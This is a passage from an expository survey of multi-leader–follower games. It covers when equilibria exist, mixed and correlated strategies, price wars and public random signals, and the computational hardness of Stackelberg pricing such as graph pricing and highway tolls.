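Recent work weakens the assumptions about the followers or changes what counts as an equilibrium. Hori, Okuno and Fukuda (2026), in *A Regularized Nikaido–Isoda Function Approach to Multi-Leader–Follower Games*, do not assume that the followers' problems are convex. They replace the two-stage game with an approximate one-stage game among the leaders, using a penalty based on how much the followers could gain by deviating, and analyse how the equilibria of the two games are related. Pang and Fukushima's game has no equilibrium, so this approach can't establish one there.

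*Mobility-as-a-service (MaaS) system as a multi-leader-multi-follower game* (2026) studies platforms that set trip prices and pay wholesale prices for transport services. It proves that a "variational" equilibrium, in which prices and travel choices satisfy a combined set of first-order conditions, exists for any wholesale prices. Such a point is guaranteed to be a Nash equilibrium only if each platform's profit has a suitable shape, such as being concave in the platform's own prices.

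A point can satisfy the leaders' first-order conditions without being an equilibrium. Smoothing the kink in Pang and Fukushima's example creates a line of such points close to x₁ + x₂ = 1, and leader 2's cost is at its peak at each of them.

Other extensions have only one leader, so they don't address competition between leaders. *Stability of ideal Nash equilibrium points in generalized multi-criteria games, interval-valued games* (2026) covers followers who judge outcomes by several criteria instead of a single payoff. An "ideal" equilibrium is demanding because each follower's choice must be best on every criterion at once.

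In *An existence theorem for single leader multi-follower games with direct preference maps*, Chummongkhon, Kumam and Chaipunya (2025) specify which choices are available to each follower in each situation and which alternatives it would prefer, instead of using numerical payoffs. The followers are in equilibrium if none of them has an available alternative that it prefers. They prove that a limit of follower equilibria is also an equilibrium, so an optimistic leader with a suitably continuous cost function has a best choice.

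Under the stated assumptions, the followers' preferences can hardly matter. The situations in which a follower has a better option must form an open set, meaning one that contains none of its boundary points, and so must the situations in which the follower has no better option. The set of all situations is convex, and a convex set can't be divided into two non-empty open parts. So a follower must either always have a better option, which rules out equilibrium, or never have one. In the games that remain, the leader can influence the followers only by changing which choices are available to them.

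## Does letting the players randomise restore an equilibrium?

Randomising often restores an equilibrium. A leader who randomises draws its choice from a probability distribution, and the followers respond to the choice it has drawn. An equilibrium in randomised strategies exists if every player has finitely many options. One also exists if the leaders choose from closed, bounded sets and the followers' response is unique and continuous. But some games with two leaders, two followers and continuous payoffs have no subgame-perfect equilibrium, even when the players can randomise.

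### Two cases where randomising is enough

*Dynamic games with (almost) perfect information* (He and Sun, 2020) credits the existence result for finite games to Selten's 1965 paper. The proof uses case-by-case backward induction. Each game solved along the way is finite, so by Nash's theorem it has an equilibrium if the players may randomise.

The platform game, in which investing costs 0.4 and can earn 1, had no pure equilibrium if the users chose A when both companies had invested and B otherwise. In the mixed equilibrium, A invests with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. If A invests, it gains 0.6 when B also invests and loses 0.4 when B does not, so its expected payoff is zero whether it invests or stays out. B's expected payoff is also zero either way, because investing gains it 0.6 when A stays out and loses it 0.4 when A invests.

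If the leaders choose from continuous ranges and the followers have a single response that varies continuously with the leaders' choices, the leaders' reduced payoffs are continuous. Glicksberg's 1952 theorem then guarantees a mixed equilibrium among the leaders. The payoffs need not be quasi-concave, because a leader's expected payoff is always linear in the probabilities it assigns to its choices.

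In Pang and Fukushima's game, leader 1 wants the follower's response y = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂) to be small and leader 2 wants it to be large. In a mixed equilibrium, leader 1 chooses ½, and leader 2 chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability. Leader 1's expected cost is then

½x₁ + ½(1 − x₁) = ½

whatever x₁ is, so it can't do better than ½. Leader 2's best replies to ½ are 0 and 1, as shown earlier, so it is willing to randomise between them. Leader 1 may randomise too, as long as its choices average ½.

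The follower sees which number leader 2 has drawn, and chooses ½ if it is 0 and 0 if it is 1. If the follower knew only the probabilities, it would always choose 0, and the leaders would be playing a different game.

### A price war between sellers with limited stock

Suppose two sellers each have two units and no costs. Three buyers each want one unit and value it at 1. They buy from the cheaper seller until it runs out, so it sells two units and the other seller sells one. At equal prices, each seller sells 1.5 units on average.

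No pair of prices between 0 and 1 is stable:

- If the prices differ, the cheaper seller can charge slightly more and still sell two units.
- If the prices are equal and positive, either seller can sell two units by charging slightly less.
- If both prices are zero, either seller can charge 1 and sell one unit.

If the sellers took turns changing their prices, they would undercut each other until the price reached ½. Below ½, two sales bring in less than 1, so a seller would do better to charge 1 and sell one unit. The undercutting would then start again.

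To find the mixed equilibrium, let F(p) be the probability that the rival charges less than p. A seller who charges p sells one unit if the rival is cheaper and two if not, so it expects to earn p(2 − F(p)). A seller is willing to randomise only if it expects to earn the same at every price it might draw. At a price of 1, the rival is certain to be cheaper and the seller earns 1. Therefore p(2 − F(p)) = 1, which gives

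F(p) = 2 − 1/p for p between ½ and 1.

This rises from 0 at p = ½ to 1 at p = 1. Each seller expects to earn 1. A price below ½ would earn less, so neither seller can gain by deviating. The average posted price is about 0.69, but buyers pay ⅔ on average because more of them buy from the cheaper seller.

After the draw, at least one seller will wish it had charged a different price. For instance, if the prices are 0.6 and 0.9, the cheaper seller would rather have charged 0.89. As with pure strategies, the equilibrium depends on leaders being unable to revise their choices.

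The sellers randomise only because their stock is neither very small nor very large. With one unit each, both would charge 1 and sell out, while with three units each, they would undercut each other to zero.

Kreps and Scheinkman, in *Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes*, find the same pattern when total demand depends on price. Suppose two firms have no production costs and can sell a total of Q units at a price of 12 − Q. If each has a capacity of 4, each charges 4, sells everything and earns 16. If each has a capacity of 6, selling everything would push the price to zero. Each firm then draws a price at random between 1.5 and 3 and expects to earn 9.

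When firms with unequal capacities randomise their prices, the larger one tends to charge more. Kreps and Scheinkman explain that the smaller firm is more at risk of being undersold, so the larger firm must price less aggressively to keep the smaller one indifferent among its prices.

These results assume that the cheaper firm serves the customers who value the good most. Kreps and Scheinkman warn that this assumption matters, but it makes no difference in the game with three buyers because they all value the good equally.

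If the firms first choose their capacities, at a cost, the unique equilibrium outcome is the same as under ordinary quantity competition. Both firms charge a definite price in that outcome, but a firm still needs the mixed prices to work out what it would earn if it built more capacity.

Sellers with unlimited stock may also randomise if some of their customers can't buy elsewhere. *Bertrand Networks* (Babaioff, Lucier and Nisan, 2013) studies this case. If two sellers have one such captive buyer each and compete for a third, their prices follow the same cumulative distribution, 2 − 1/p. If only seller 1 has a captive buyer, it charges a price of 1 with probability ½, and seller 2 expects to earn ½. Seller 2 would earn nothing if it could also sell to that captive buyer, because the sellers would then compete for every customer and prices would fall to zero.

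Babaioff and colleagues also simulated this last example with two sellers who repeatedly respond to the prices their rival has charged so far. The resulting prices came close to the equilibrium distribution, although neither seller was randomising deliberately.

A pure equilibrium can fail to exist even with only one buyer. *Price Competition, Fluctuations, and Welfare Guarantees* (2014) gives an example with two sellers, who have two units each, and one buyer, who values successive units at 5, 5, 3 and 1. The buyer cannot take all four units in a pure equilibrium, because each unit would have to cost 1, and a seller could then earn 3 instead of 2 by charging 3 and selling one unit. The paper also rules out pure equilibria with any other number of sales.

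### Prices that tie

Glicksberg's theorem does not apply to price wars because sales jump when one seller undercuts the other. *Price and capacity competition in balancing markets with energy storage* (2015) notes that games with such jumps can lack even a mixed equilibrium, although its own pricing game always has one. Babaioff and colleagues prove that a mixed equilibrium also always exists in their networks of sellers. Their proof uses a general theorem by Leo Simon and William Zame, as *Price Competition in Online Combinatorial Markets* (2014) explains.

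Simon and Zame's 1990 theorem leaves the tie-breaking rule open and guarantees a mixed equilibrium for at least one way of resolving ties, if the set of possible payoffs at each profile meets two conditions. The set must include every limit of possible payoffs at nearby profiles, and it must be convex, so that any average of two possible payoffs is also possible. In the price war, sellers who charge the same price could share the buyers in any proportion, so the set is convex.

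The same theorem applies to leaders who face a single follower. A follower who is indifferent between two responses can randomise between them, which gives the leaders any average of the two outcomes.

Two followers may not be able to do this. The users in the platform game have two pure equilibria and a mixed one, in which each independently picks a platform with equal probability. They then both end up on A with probability ¼ and both on B with probability ¼. No equilibrium puts both on A half the time and both on B the other half, because that would require them to randomise together.

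### Punters, greyhounds and referees

Harris (1990), in *The Existence of Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium in Games with Simultaneous Moves*, shows that this can prevent any equilibrium from existing. The game has three stages, with two players moving simultaneously in each:

1. Punters A and B choose amounts a and b between 0 and 1. Each greyhound gets an injection of size a + b.
2. Greyhounds C and D choose their finishing times, between 0 and 1.
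3. Referees E and F see the times, and each names a winner.

The payoffs are as follows:

- Punter A gets 1 − a if both referees name C, and −1 − a otherwise. Punter B gets 1 − b if both name D, and −1 − b otherwise.
- A greyhound that finishes in time t gets 2t if referee E names it the winner, and 1 − (a + b)(1 − t) if not.
- Each referee gets the finishing time of the greyhound it does not name.

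All these payoffs are continuous, and every player chooses from a closed, bounded set.

The referees name the faster greyhound, and are indifferent if there is a tie. Each greyhound wants to run slowly but still win, so the race resembles a price war. If the injection s = a + b is positive, both greyhounds draw times between ½ and 1, and the probability of a time below t is

(2t − 1)/(2t − 1 + s(1 − t)).

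Any time in this range gives a greyhound an expected payoff of 1. The chance of a tie is zero, so the referees always agree, and each greyhound wins half the time. The punters' expected payoffs are therefore −a and −b.

As the injection gets smaller, the times cluster more closely around ½. With no injection, both greyhounds take exactly ½, and the referees are indifferent. Suppose E names C with probability p and F names C with probability q. Punter A expects 2pq − 1, and punter B expects 2(1 − p)(1 − q) − 1. At least one of these is negative, because if pq is at least ½, then p and q are each at least ½, so (1 − p)(1 − q) is at most ¼.

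Neither punter will pay for an injection in equilibrium, because half of any positive amount would have the same effect and cost less. But if both pay nothing, at least one of them has a negative expected payoff, and could raise it to almost zero by paying for a tiny injection. So no equilibrium exists, even if everyone may randomise.

The referees can use the greyhounds' random times to agree on a winner if there has been an injection. Without one, they can be sure of agreeing only if they always name C or always name D, and in each case one punter would rather pay for a tiny injection.

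### Two leaders and two followers

Harris explains that any counterexample of this kind needs at least two players in the first stage and two in the second. A single player in the second stage could randomise between responses, so Simon and Zame's theorem would apply to the first stage. A single player in the first stage would always have a best choice if the later players broke ties in that player's favour. Harris's game has three stages, and the paper leaves open whether two are enough.

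They are. Robson, Harris and Reny (1995), in *The Existence of Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium in Continuous Games with Almost Perfect Information*, present a game with two leaders and two followers that has no subgame-perfect equilibrium. Myerson and Reny (2015), in *Sequential Equilibria of Multi-Stage Games with Infinite Sets of Types and Actions*, give its payoffs:

| Player | Chooses | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
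| Leader 1 | A number x₁ from −1 to 1 | −x₁², minus 10 if the followers choose differently; also minus the size of x₁ if leader 2 and follower 1 match, or plus the size of x₁ if they don't |
| Leader 2 | L or R | After L, 1 if follower 1 matches and −1 if not; after R, 2 if follower 1 matches and −2 if not |
| Each follower | L or R | −x₁ from L, x₁ from R |

Both followers choose L if x₁ is negative and R if it is positive, and they are indifferent at zero. Leader 2 wants to match follower 1's choice. Leader 1 wants leader 2 and follower 1 not to match, but also wants x₁ to be close to zero and the two followers to make the same choice.

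To see that there is no equilibrium, consider how often leader 2 chooses each option:

- **L more often than R.** Leader 1 then has a single best choice, which is positive and makes follower 1 choose R. Leader 2 would therefore switch to R.
- **R more often than L.** Leader 1's best choice is now negative and makes follower 1 choose L, so leader 2 would switch to L.
- **Both equally often.** Leader 1 then gets −x₁² from any x₁ other than zero. If the followers might disagree at zero, leader 1 wants the smallest possible non-zero number, which does not exist. So the followers must always agree at zero, and leader 1 chooses zero. Because they act independently, they can be sure of agreeing only if neither randomises. Leader 2 then gets 1 or −1 for certain from L and 2 or −2 for certain from R. These are never equal, so leader 2 would not randomise.

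The game does have approximate equilibria. Suppose leader 1 chooses 0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, and leader 2 chooses L or R with equal probability. Leader 2 expects zero from either option. Leader 1 gets −0.01 and could get at most zero by deviating. Replacing 0.1 with a smaller positive number makes this possible gain as small as one likes.

As that number approaches zero, the followers still match each other and remain unpredictable, but at zero they have nothing random to coordinate on. Myerson and Reny (2020) prove in *Perfect Conditional ε-Equilibria of Multi-Stage Games* that approximate equilibria exist in a large class of games with infinitely many options, including many where some players have private information.

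He and Sun point out that only one of the four players has a continuous choice. If leader 1 had to round x₁ to two decimal places, the game would be finite and an equilibrium would exist. In one such equilibrium, leader 1 chooses 0.01 or −0.01 with equal probability, and the followers would randomise independently if x₁ were zero. Real prices come in whole cents, so this kind of failure arises partly because the model treats choices as continuous. But the equilibrium depends on the rounding, because leader 1 always uses the smallest step available.

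### A public random signal

Robson and colleagues restore the existence of an equilibrium by letting all players see a random signal that does not affect anyone's payoff. In the game with two leaders and two followers, a coin toss after the leaders have moved is enough. If x₁ is zero, both followers choose L on heads and R on tails. Leader 1 can then choose zero without risking a disagreement. Leader 2 expects zero from either option, so is willing to choose each with equal probability. In Harris's game, the two referees could use a coin toss to settle a tie.

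More generally, the signal lets followers switch between equilibria together, so any average of their equilibrium outcomes becomes possible. The set of expected payoffs for the leaders is therefore convex.

The signal can also create new outcomes in games that already had an equilibrium. If the platform users always follow a coin toss, each company expects ½ − 0.4 = 0.1 from investing, and both invest. Without a signal, there is no equilibrium in which both companies are certain to invest, because at least one would expect a loss.

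With the signal, an equilibrium exists whenever players choose from closed, bounded sets that change continuously with earlier choices, payoffs are continuous, and any random events also depend continuously on earlier choices. Harris's proof first works backwards to find all the payoffs that equilibrium play could produce from each point on. It then works forwards, choosing one of these equilibria to follow and, for each deviation, the later equilibrium that is worst for the player who deviated.

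The signal is unnecessary in finite games, in zero-sum games, and in games where players move one at a time and there are no random events. Robson and colleagues argue that it is the smallest change that reliably restores existence in their class of games. But someone has to supply the signal, and buyers would have to agree on how to respond to it. Barelli and Duggan (2021), in *Subgame-perfect equilibrium in games with almost perfect information*, acknowledge that such coordination can be hard to justify economically.

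### When ordinary uncertainty is enough

Chance events that are already part of the game can replace the signal. Suppose demand or the weather is random, and the followers see the outcome before they respond. He and Sun prove that a subgame-perfect equilibrium exists without a separate signal if the distribution of outcomes is atomless, meaning that no single outcome has positive probability, and if the players' options and payoffs satisfy continuity conditions. The followers can then play one equilibrium for some outcomes and another for the rest, dividing the outcomes so that each equilibrium is played with the required probability.

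Barelli and Duggan show that in games with atomless chance events, every equilibrium that uses a public signal has a counterpart that uses no signal and gives every player the same expected payoff. This holds even when the chance events, unlike a coin toss, affect payoffs, as demand and the weather may.

He and Sun illustrate the condition with an example adapted from a 2003 paper by Luttmer and Mariotti. Players 1 and 2 in turn choose numbers a₁ and a₂ between 0 and 1. Chance then draws x uniformly between −(2 + ε − a₁ − a₂) and 2 + ε − a₁ − a₂. Players 3 and 4 see x and respond in turn. Their response gives players 1 and 2 payoffs of 2a₁ and a₂ if x is below −ε, and a₁ and 2a₂ if x is above ε. If x is between −ε and ε, either response can occur in equilibrium, as can some others.

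If ε is zero, players 1 and 2 each expect 1.5 times their own number unless both choose 1, so each wants to choose as high a number as possible. But if both choose 1, x is always zero. Players 3 and 4 then have nothing random to respond to, and whatever they do, player 1 or player 2 gets at most 1. That player would do better by choosing a number just below 1, so there is no equilibrium. If ε is positive, x is random even when both choose 1, so players 3 and 4 can respond to its sign, and players 1 and 2 each expect 1.5. The game with ε at zero lacks an equilibrium only because x stops being random at a single pair of choices.

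### Leaders who commit to a joint plan

Leaders can also coordinate their choices. In *Computing Correlated Strategies to Commit to with Multiple Leaders*, Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti study finite games in which leaders agree on a joint probability distribution over everyone's actions. A device draws an action for each player from this distribution and tells each player only their own. Leaders who joined the agreement must play their assigned action, while followers do so only if it is in their interest.

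The followers know the distribution of the leaders' actions but don't see which actions are drawn, so the model does not describe sellers who post prices. It is closer to a model of a cartel that runs a joint strategy.

Before the draw, the leaders take turns deciding whether to stay in the agreement. A leader who opts out becomes a follower, and the device may then use a different distribution. In an example with two leaders, the agreement gives leader 1 a payoff of 5 and leader 2 nothing. If leader 2 opts out, both get zero, so leader 2 has no reason to leave. But the threat of zero payoffs is not credible, because once leader 2 had left, leader 1 could get 1 by opting out too. Another agreement gives the leaders 4 and 1. Either leader would get 1 after opting out, so neither gains by leaving, and no leader would want to leave later.

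Castiglioni and colleagues define three kinds of equilibrium:

- In the first, no leader wants to be the first to opt out. The agreement must also be efficient, so that no other agreement meeting this condition makes one leader better off without hurting another.
- The second also requires that no leader wants to opt out after others have left.
- The third also requires the distribution to be efficient for the remaining leaders after any sequence of departures.

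The first two always exist, because a device can use the same correlated equilibrium (a distribution that every player would follow voluntarily) whoever leaves. Opting out then changes nothing, so the agreement satisfies the stability conditions. The third may not exist. In one game with three leaders, leaders 1 and 2 could each get 2 by being the first to leave, so each would need at least 2 to stay, but no outcome gives the two of them more than 3 in total.

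The computing time depends on a subroutine that finds the best distribution for given incentive constraints. With n leaders, n + 2 calls to it are enough to find an equilibrium of the first kind that maximises a chosen weighted sum of the leaders' payoffs. Finding an equilibrium of the second kind takes n + 1 calls, but finding the best one is intractable. Even checking that no leader would want to opt out after any sequence of departures is intractable in general.

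For the best equilibrium of the second kind, Castiglioni and colleagues reduce the number of subroutine calls to at most n2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1. With ten leaders, that is 5,121 calls, even though there are almost ten million possible sequences of departures. The subroutine is fast when the game is given as a full table of payoffs, and for some games with a more compact description, such as games in which all players are interchangeable.

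## Why is setting the best prices hard even for a single leader?

Finding the best prices can be hard even for one seller whose rivals' prices stay fixed. The task is easy if the seller has a single product and each buyer will pay up to some budget for one unit. The best price then equals one of the budgets, so the seller can try each one. The task can become hard when there are several products and buyers combine them.

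### NP-hardness and Σ₂ᵖ

Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the problem's description. If the time grows as the cube of the number of products, doubling that number multiplies the time by eight. If the time grows as 2ⁿ, where n is the number of products, adding just one product doubles it.

Complexity theory deals with yes-or-no questions, so we ask whether some list of prices earns the seller at least T. The class NP contains the questions for which a yes answer can be checked quickly with the right evidence. Here the evidence is the list of prices, as long as it is easy to work out what the buyers will do. The best-known problem in NP is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Checking one choice is easy, but a formula with 100 variables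 has 2¹⁰⁰ possible choices.

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. It is NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Most researchers believe that NP-hard problems have no fast methods, though nobody has proved it. To show that a pricing problem is NP-hard, one can translate each formula into a market where the seller can earn T if and only if the formula is satisfiable.

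Questions in Σ₂ᵖ have the form "is there a choice such that every reply satisfies a quickly checkable condition?" A chess problem that asks for a forced mate in two has this form, since checking White's first move requires considering all of Black's replies. Pricing also has this form when the follower's own problem is hard. The question is then whether there are prices at which no alternative is better for the follower than the purchase the leader wants. If the follower's problem is easy, one can compute the best alternative directly, and the question is in NP.

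Robert Jeroslow showed in 1985 that difficulty rises with the number of levels of decision. A linear program, which maximises a linear function subject to linear inequalities, is easy to solve, but a bilevel program can be NP-hard even if both players' problems are linear. Suppose the leader picks x between 0 and 1, and the follower then picks the largest y that exceeds neither x nor 1 − x. If the leader wants y to be zero, it must choose x = 0 or x = 1. The follower's response thus makes the leader's continuous choice a yes-or-no decision, and many such decisions can encode a Boolean formula. Linear programs with three levels are Σ₂ᵖ-hard, and each further level of decision raises the hardness by one level of the polynomial hierarchy.

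*An Approximation Algorithm for Stackelberg Network Pricing* (Roch, Savard and Marcotte, 2005) cites a further result by Vicente, Savard and Júdice that, in linear bilevel programs, it is NP-hard even to certify that no small change would help the leader. These theorems cover bilevel programs in general, so the hardness of pricing has to be proved separately.

### Three buyers and three products

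Suppose a seller with no costs sets prices of zero or more for products A, B and C. Each of three buyers wants a particular pair, and buys it if the total price is within budget:

| Buyer wants | Budget | Pays if A = 1, B = 1, C = 0 | Pays if A = 3, B = 1, C = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| B and C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C and A | 1 | 1 | Nothing |
| Total | | 4 | 5 |

To serve all three buyers, the seller can charge at most 1 for A and at most 1 for B. The first buyer then pays at most 2, and total revenue is at most 4. The second set of prices loses one buyer but earns 5. This is the maximum, because the buyers' budgets total 6 and each buyer has a budget of at least 1, so losing any of them leaves at most 5.

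A seller who starts from the first set of prices and tries small changes will not find the second. Raising A slightly above 1 loses the third buyer, and revenue falls from 4 to just over 3. Revenue returns to 4 only when A reaches 2. The earlier example with two profit peaks had the same problem, but here there can be a great many peaks.

Without the ban on negative prices, the seller could charge 2 for A, 2 for B and −1 for C. All three buyers would then pay their full budgets, and revenue would be 6.

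Once the seller has decided which buyers to serve, finding the best prices is an easy linear program. Deciding whom to serve is hard because the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of buyers. Three buyers form 8 possible sets, 20 form about a million, and 50 form about 10¹⁵. An algorithm can skip many of these sets, but if the problem is NP-hard, no algorithm is likely to be fast in every market.

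### Buyers who accept or reject a bundle

The example belongs to a family called graph pricing, in which products are points and each buyer is a line joining the two products that buyer wants. The seller has unlimited copies of everything. Lee (2014), in *Hardness of Graph Pricing Through Generalized Max-Dicut*, describes a simple algorithm that earns at least a quarter of the maximum on average:

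1. Toss a coin for each product, and make the product free if the coin lands heads.
2. For each remaining product, choose the price that earns the most from buyers whose other product is free.

Suppose a buyer purchases a pair of products under the best possible prices. For each product in the pair, there is a ¼ chance that the algorithm makes the other one free and leaves this one to be priced. The buyer can then still afford this product at its old price, because the pair costs no more than before. Charging the old prices for the remaining products would therefore earn at least a quarter of the maximum revenue on average, and step 2 earns at least as much.

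In the three-buyer market, the algorithm earns 3 on average, well above the guaranteed 1.25. In two of the eight possible coin-toss outcomes, its prices earn the full 5.

Lee proved that no fast algorithm can guarantee a fraction above ¼, assuming the Unique Games Conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) roughly describes the conjecture as the claim that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation is enough. More exactly, it concerns puzzles in which each constraint links two variables, and the value of either determines the value of the other. Under the conjecture, it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which almost all constraints can hold together from puzzles in which almost none can.

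OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture in October 2026, along with a computer-checkable version (Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). Lee's limit is therefore now a theorem, so guaranteeing any fixed fraction above ¼ is NP-hard. Previously, the only limit known without assuming the conjecture was that one could not get arbitrarily close to the maximum. The limit of ¼ also applies if each buyer wants just the cheaper of two products.

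Lee's proof uses unusual markets in which each pair of products attracts a group of identical buyers, and budgets differ between groups by enormous factors. Poorer groups have more members, so a group's total budget does not depend on how rich its members are. To earn much from many groups at once, the seller must in effect make one product in a pair free and set the price of the other to what each member of the group can spend. But a product's price can match only one budget level, and making the product free for one group gives up what other groups would have paid for it. Choosing among these conflicting demands is a problem of the kind the conjecture covers.

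Larger bundles make the guarantees worse. If each buyer wants up to k products, known algorithms guarantee a fraction of the maximum proportional to 1/k. *Independent Set, Induced Matching, and Pricing* (Chalermsook, Laekhanukit and Nanongkai, 2013) proves that no fast algorithm can do much better when k is a sufficiently large constant. None can come within a factor of k^(1−ε) of the maximum for a fixed ε > 0, assuming only that NP-complete problems have no fast randomised algorithms that never make mistakes.

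If bundles can be very large, the best known guarantee depends instead on the number of products n, and is roughly 1/√n. Chalermsook and colleagues proved a nearly matching limit assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that satisfiability takes exponential time even when each clause has only three variables. OpenAI refuted this hypothesis in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that results that relied on the hypothesis may still be true, but they have lost their original basis.

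The limit for large bundles still has some support. The proof turns a formula of length N into a market with about Nh products and 2ʰ buyers, where a good enough approximation would show whether the formula is satisfiable. If h is N^0.9, deciding satisfiability this way would take roughly 2^(N^0.9) steps, far fewer than the new algorithm needs. So a limit close to √n would follow from the weaker assumption that satisfiability can't be decided that quickly, which the new algorithm does not contradict.

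### Buyers who choose the cheapest route

Martine Labbé, Patrice Marcotte and Gilles Savard introduced a different pricing problem in 1998 to help set highway tolls. The leader sets tolls on the roads it owns in a network, while the other roads have fixed costs. A traveller sees the tolls and takes the cheapest route. Choosing the best tolls is hard, even though any navigation app can find the traveller's cheapest route.

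One reason is that the leader's own roads can compete with one another. Suppose a traveller wants to get from Start to Finish, and there are two junctions on the way, North and South:

| Road | Owner | Cost to the traveller |
|---|---|---|
| Start to North | Leader | Toll a |
| South to Finish | Leader | Toll b |
| North to South, one way | Public | 0 |
| Start to South | Rival | 2 |
| North to Finish | Rival | 2 |
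| Start to Finish directly | Rival | 10 |

If the leader wants the traveller to use both its roads, neither toll can exceed 2, because the traveller could replace either road with a rival's. The leader then earns at most 4. But if it charges 10 for the road from South to Finish, it can charge 8 for the road from Start to North. The traveller takes that road and then the rival's road to Finish, at a total cost of 10, which is no more than any other route. The leader earns 8 instead of 4 by making one of its roads too expensive to use. In a large network, the leader would have to compare a huge number of such choices.

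Labbé and co-authors proved that setting the best tolls is NP-hard by a reduction from the Hamiltonian path problem, which asks whether a network has a route that visits every junction exactly once. Their version allowed negative road costs and imposed minimum tolls. Roch and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard without minimum tolls, even if all the numbers are small.

As with the three buyers, the problem becomes easy once the leader has decided what to sell. Briest, Hoefer and Krysta (2008), in *Stackelberg Network Pricing Games*, note that the leader can quickly find the best tolls that make the traveller choose a given route. This is a linear program with one constraint for each alternative route. There may be too many constraints to list, but a shortest-path calculation can check whether the tolls violate any of them. The leader can repeat this for every route if there are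 only a few, but a network with 30 two-way forks in a row has over a billion routes.

### Charging one price for everything

Briest and colleagues analyse a very simple approximation: charge the same price for all the leader's items, try a range of prices, each slightly higher than the last, and keep the best. With one follower and m items, this earns at least about 1/Hₘ of the maximum, where

Hₘ = 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/m.

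For 100 items, Hₘ is about 5.2, so the guarantee is about 19%. The algorithm works for any follower who buys the cheapest combination that meets some need, as long as that combination is easy to find.

For example, suppose a traveller must cross three rivers, and the leader owns a bridge over each. The rival ferries cost 6, 3 and 2. The leader earns 11 by matching each ferry's price. If it charges the same price on every bridge, it earns at most 6, by selling one crossing at 6, two at 3 or three at 2. The ratio of 11 to 6 equals H₃, so this algorithm's guarantee can't be improved.

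The proof generalises this example. Let r be the best revenue from a single price, and let θⱼ be the highest single price at which the follower buys at least j of the leader's items. Charging θⱼ earns at least jθⱼ, so θⱼ is at most r/j. In the example, the three values are 6, 3 and 2. They always add up to what the follower would save if the leader's items were free, and the leader can't earn more than this saving. The maximum revenue is therefore at most

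r + r/2 + r/3 + … + r/m = rHₘ.

With k followers and m items, the algorithm guarantees about 1/(Hₖ + Hₘ) of the maximum. For 1,000 followers and 100 items, that is about 8%. If some followers buy much larger quantities than others, the algorithm guarantees about 1/m² of the maximum, however many followers there are.

Briest and colleagues show that, with many followers, no fast algorithm can guarantee a constant fraction of the maximum. The loss must grow at least as fast as some power of log k + log m, or some power of m if followers buy different quantities. Both results hold if, for some fixed δ > 0, some problem in NP can't be solved in 2^(n^δ) steps, even by a randomised algorithm. The algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis is much too slow to contradict this assumption.

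### Followers whose own problem is hard

Some followers must themselves solve an NP-complete problem, such as planning a delivery tour through many cities or choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Grüne, Henke and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Complexity of Stackelberg Pricing Games* that pricing for such followers is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, meaning it is one of the hardest problems in Σ₂ᵖ. Their result covers more than 50 types of follower problem, including these two, and settles earlier conjectures by other researchers.

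The proof starts from the problem of deciding, for a formula with two groups of variables, whether some values of the first group make the formula true for all values of the second. The leader chooses the first group's values through its prices. The follower then looks for values of the second group that make the formula false, which would let it avoid an expensive purchase.

The smallest case has one variable in each group, a and b. The leader sells three items, True, False and Z, each worth 2 to the follower. Competitors offer two items, Other and Escape, each worth 1 to the follower after paying for it. The follower can stay out of this market and gain 1, or choose one of True, False and Other together with one of Z and Escape. Three rules apply:

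- Choosing True makes a true, and choosing False makes a false.
- The follower can choose Other only together with Z.
- The follower can choose Escape only by giving a value of b that makes the formula false.

Suppose the leader charges 1 for True, 2 for False and 2 for Z. If the formula is "a", no value of b can make it false once the follower has chosen True. The follower gains at most 1 from any allowed combination. Choosing True and Z together gives exactly 1, so an optimistic leader expects that choice and earns 3.

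If the formula is "a and b are equal", the follower can choose True and Escape by making b false. The follower then gains 2, and the leader earns only 1. Other prices can raise the leader's revenue to 2 but no further, because the follower can always find a value of b that differs from a. So the leader can earn 3 exactly when some value of a makes the formula true for every b.

For longer formulas, the leader sells a True item and a False item for each variable in the first group, and there is still one choice between Z and Escape. Grüne and colleagues then translate this market into delivery tours, weight limits and the other problems. Each original item keeps a counterpart, so the same prices work in every case. The result also holds if prices can't be negative.

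Optimisation software often expresses yes-or-no decisions as an integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Grüne and colleagues note that, under standard assumptions, no integer program of reasonable size can express a Σ₂ᵖ-complete pricing problem.

The result assumes that followers always find their best purchase, even though finding it is NP-hard. If followers used a quick rule of thumb that the leader knew, anyone could check the revenue from a list of prices by applying the rule. The question would then be in NP, though it might still be NP-hard.

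### Markets where the best prices are easy to find

The problem is manageable when the leader has few products. Graph pricing with n products and m buyers has m + n constraints, one for each buyer's budget and one requiring each price to be at least zero. There is always a best list of prices at which n of these constraints hold with equality. With 3 products and 100 buyers, that leaves at most 176,851 lists to try, instead of 2¹⁰⁰ sets of buyers.

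A similar approach works for a single follower whose problem is easy, such as a traveller. The leader can go through every subset of its items, make the others too expensive to buy, and find the best prices at which the follower buys the whole subset. Scheder and Tantow (2026), in *Solving Stackelberg Vertex Cover on trees using split and join*, explain that these prices can be found quickly whenever the follower's problem can be solved quickly. If the leader has 10 items, there are only 1,024 subsets to check, however large the rest of the network is.

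The shape of the network can also help. Suppose a company must put a monitor on at least one end of every link in its network, as cheaply as possible. The leader sells the monitors for sites A and B. A has links to sites X and Y, B has links to Y and Z, and rivals sell monitors for X, Y and Z at 3, 5 and 2. Without the leader, the company would buy all three rival monitors for 10. If the leader's monitors were free, the company would pay nothing, so the leader can earn at most 10.

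Briest and colleagues reach this maximum by starting with all prices at zero and raising them one at a time, each until a further increase would lose the sale. Here the price for A rises to 8, and then the price for B rises to 2. With one follower, their method always finds the best prices if the sites form two groups, links run only between the groups, and all the leader's sites are in one group. If the leader has sites in both groups, the problem is NP-complete, but a fast algorithm guarantees half of the maximum.

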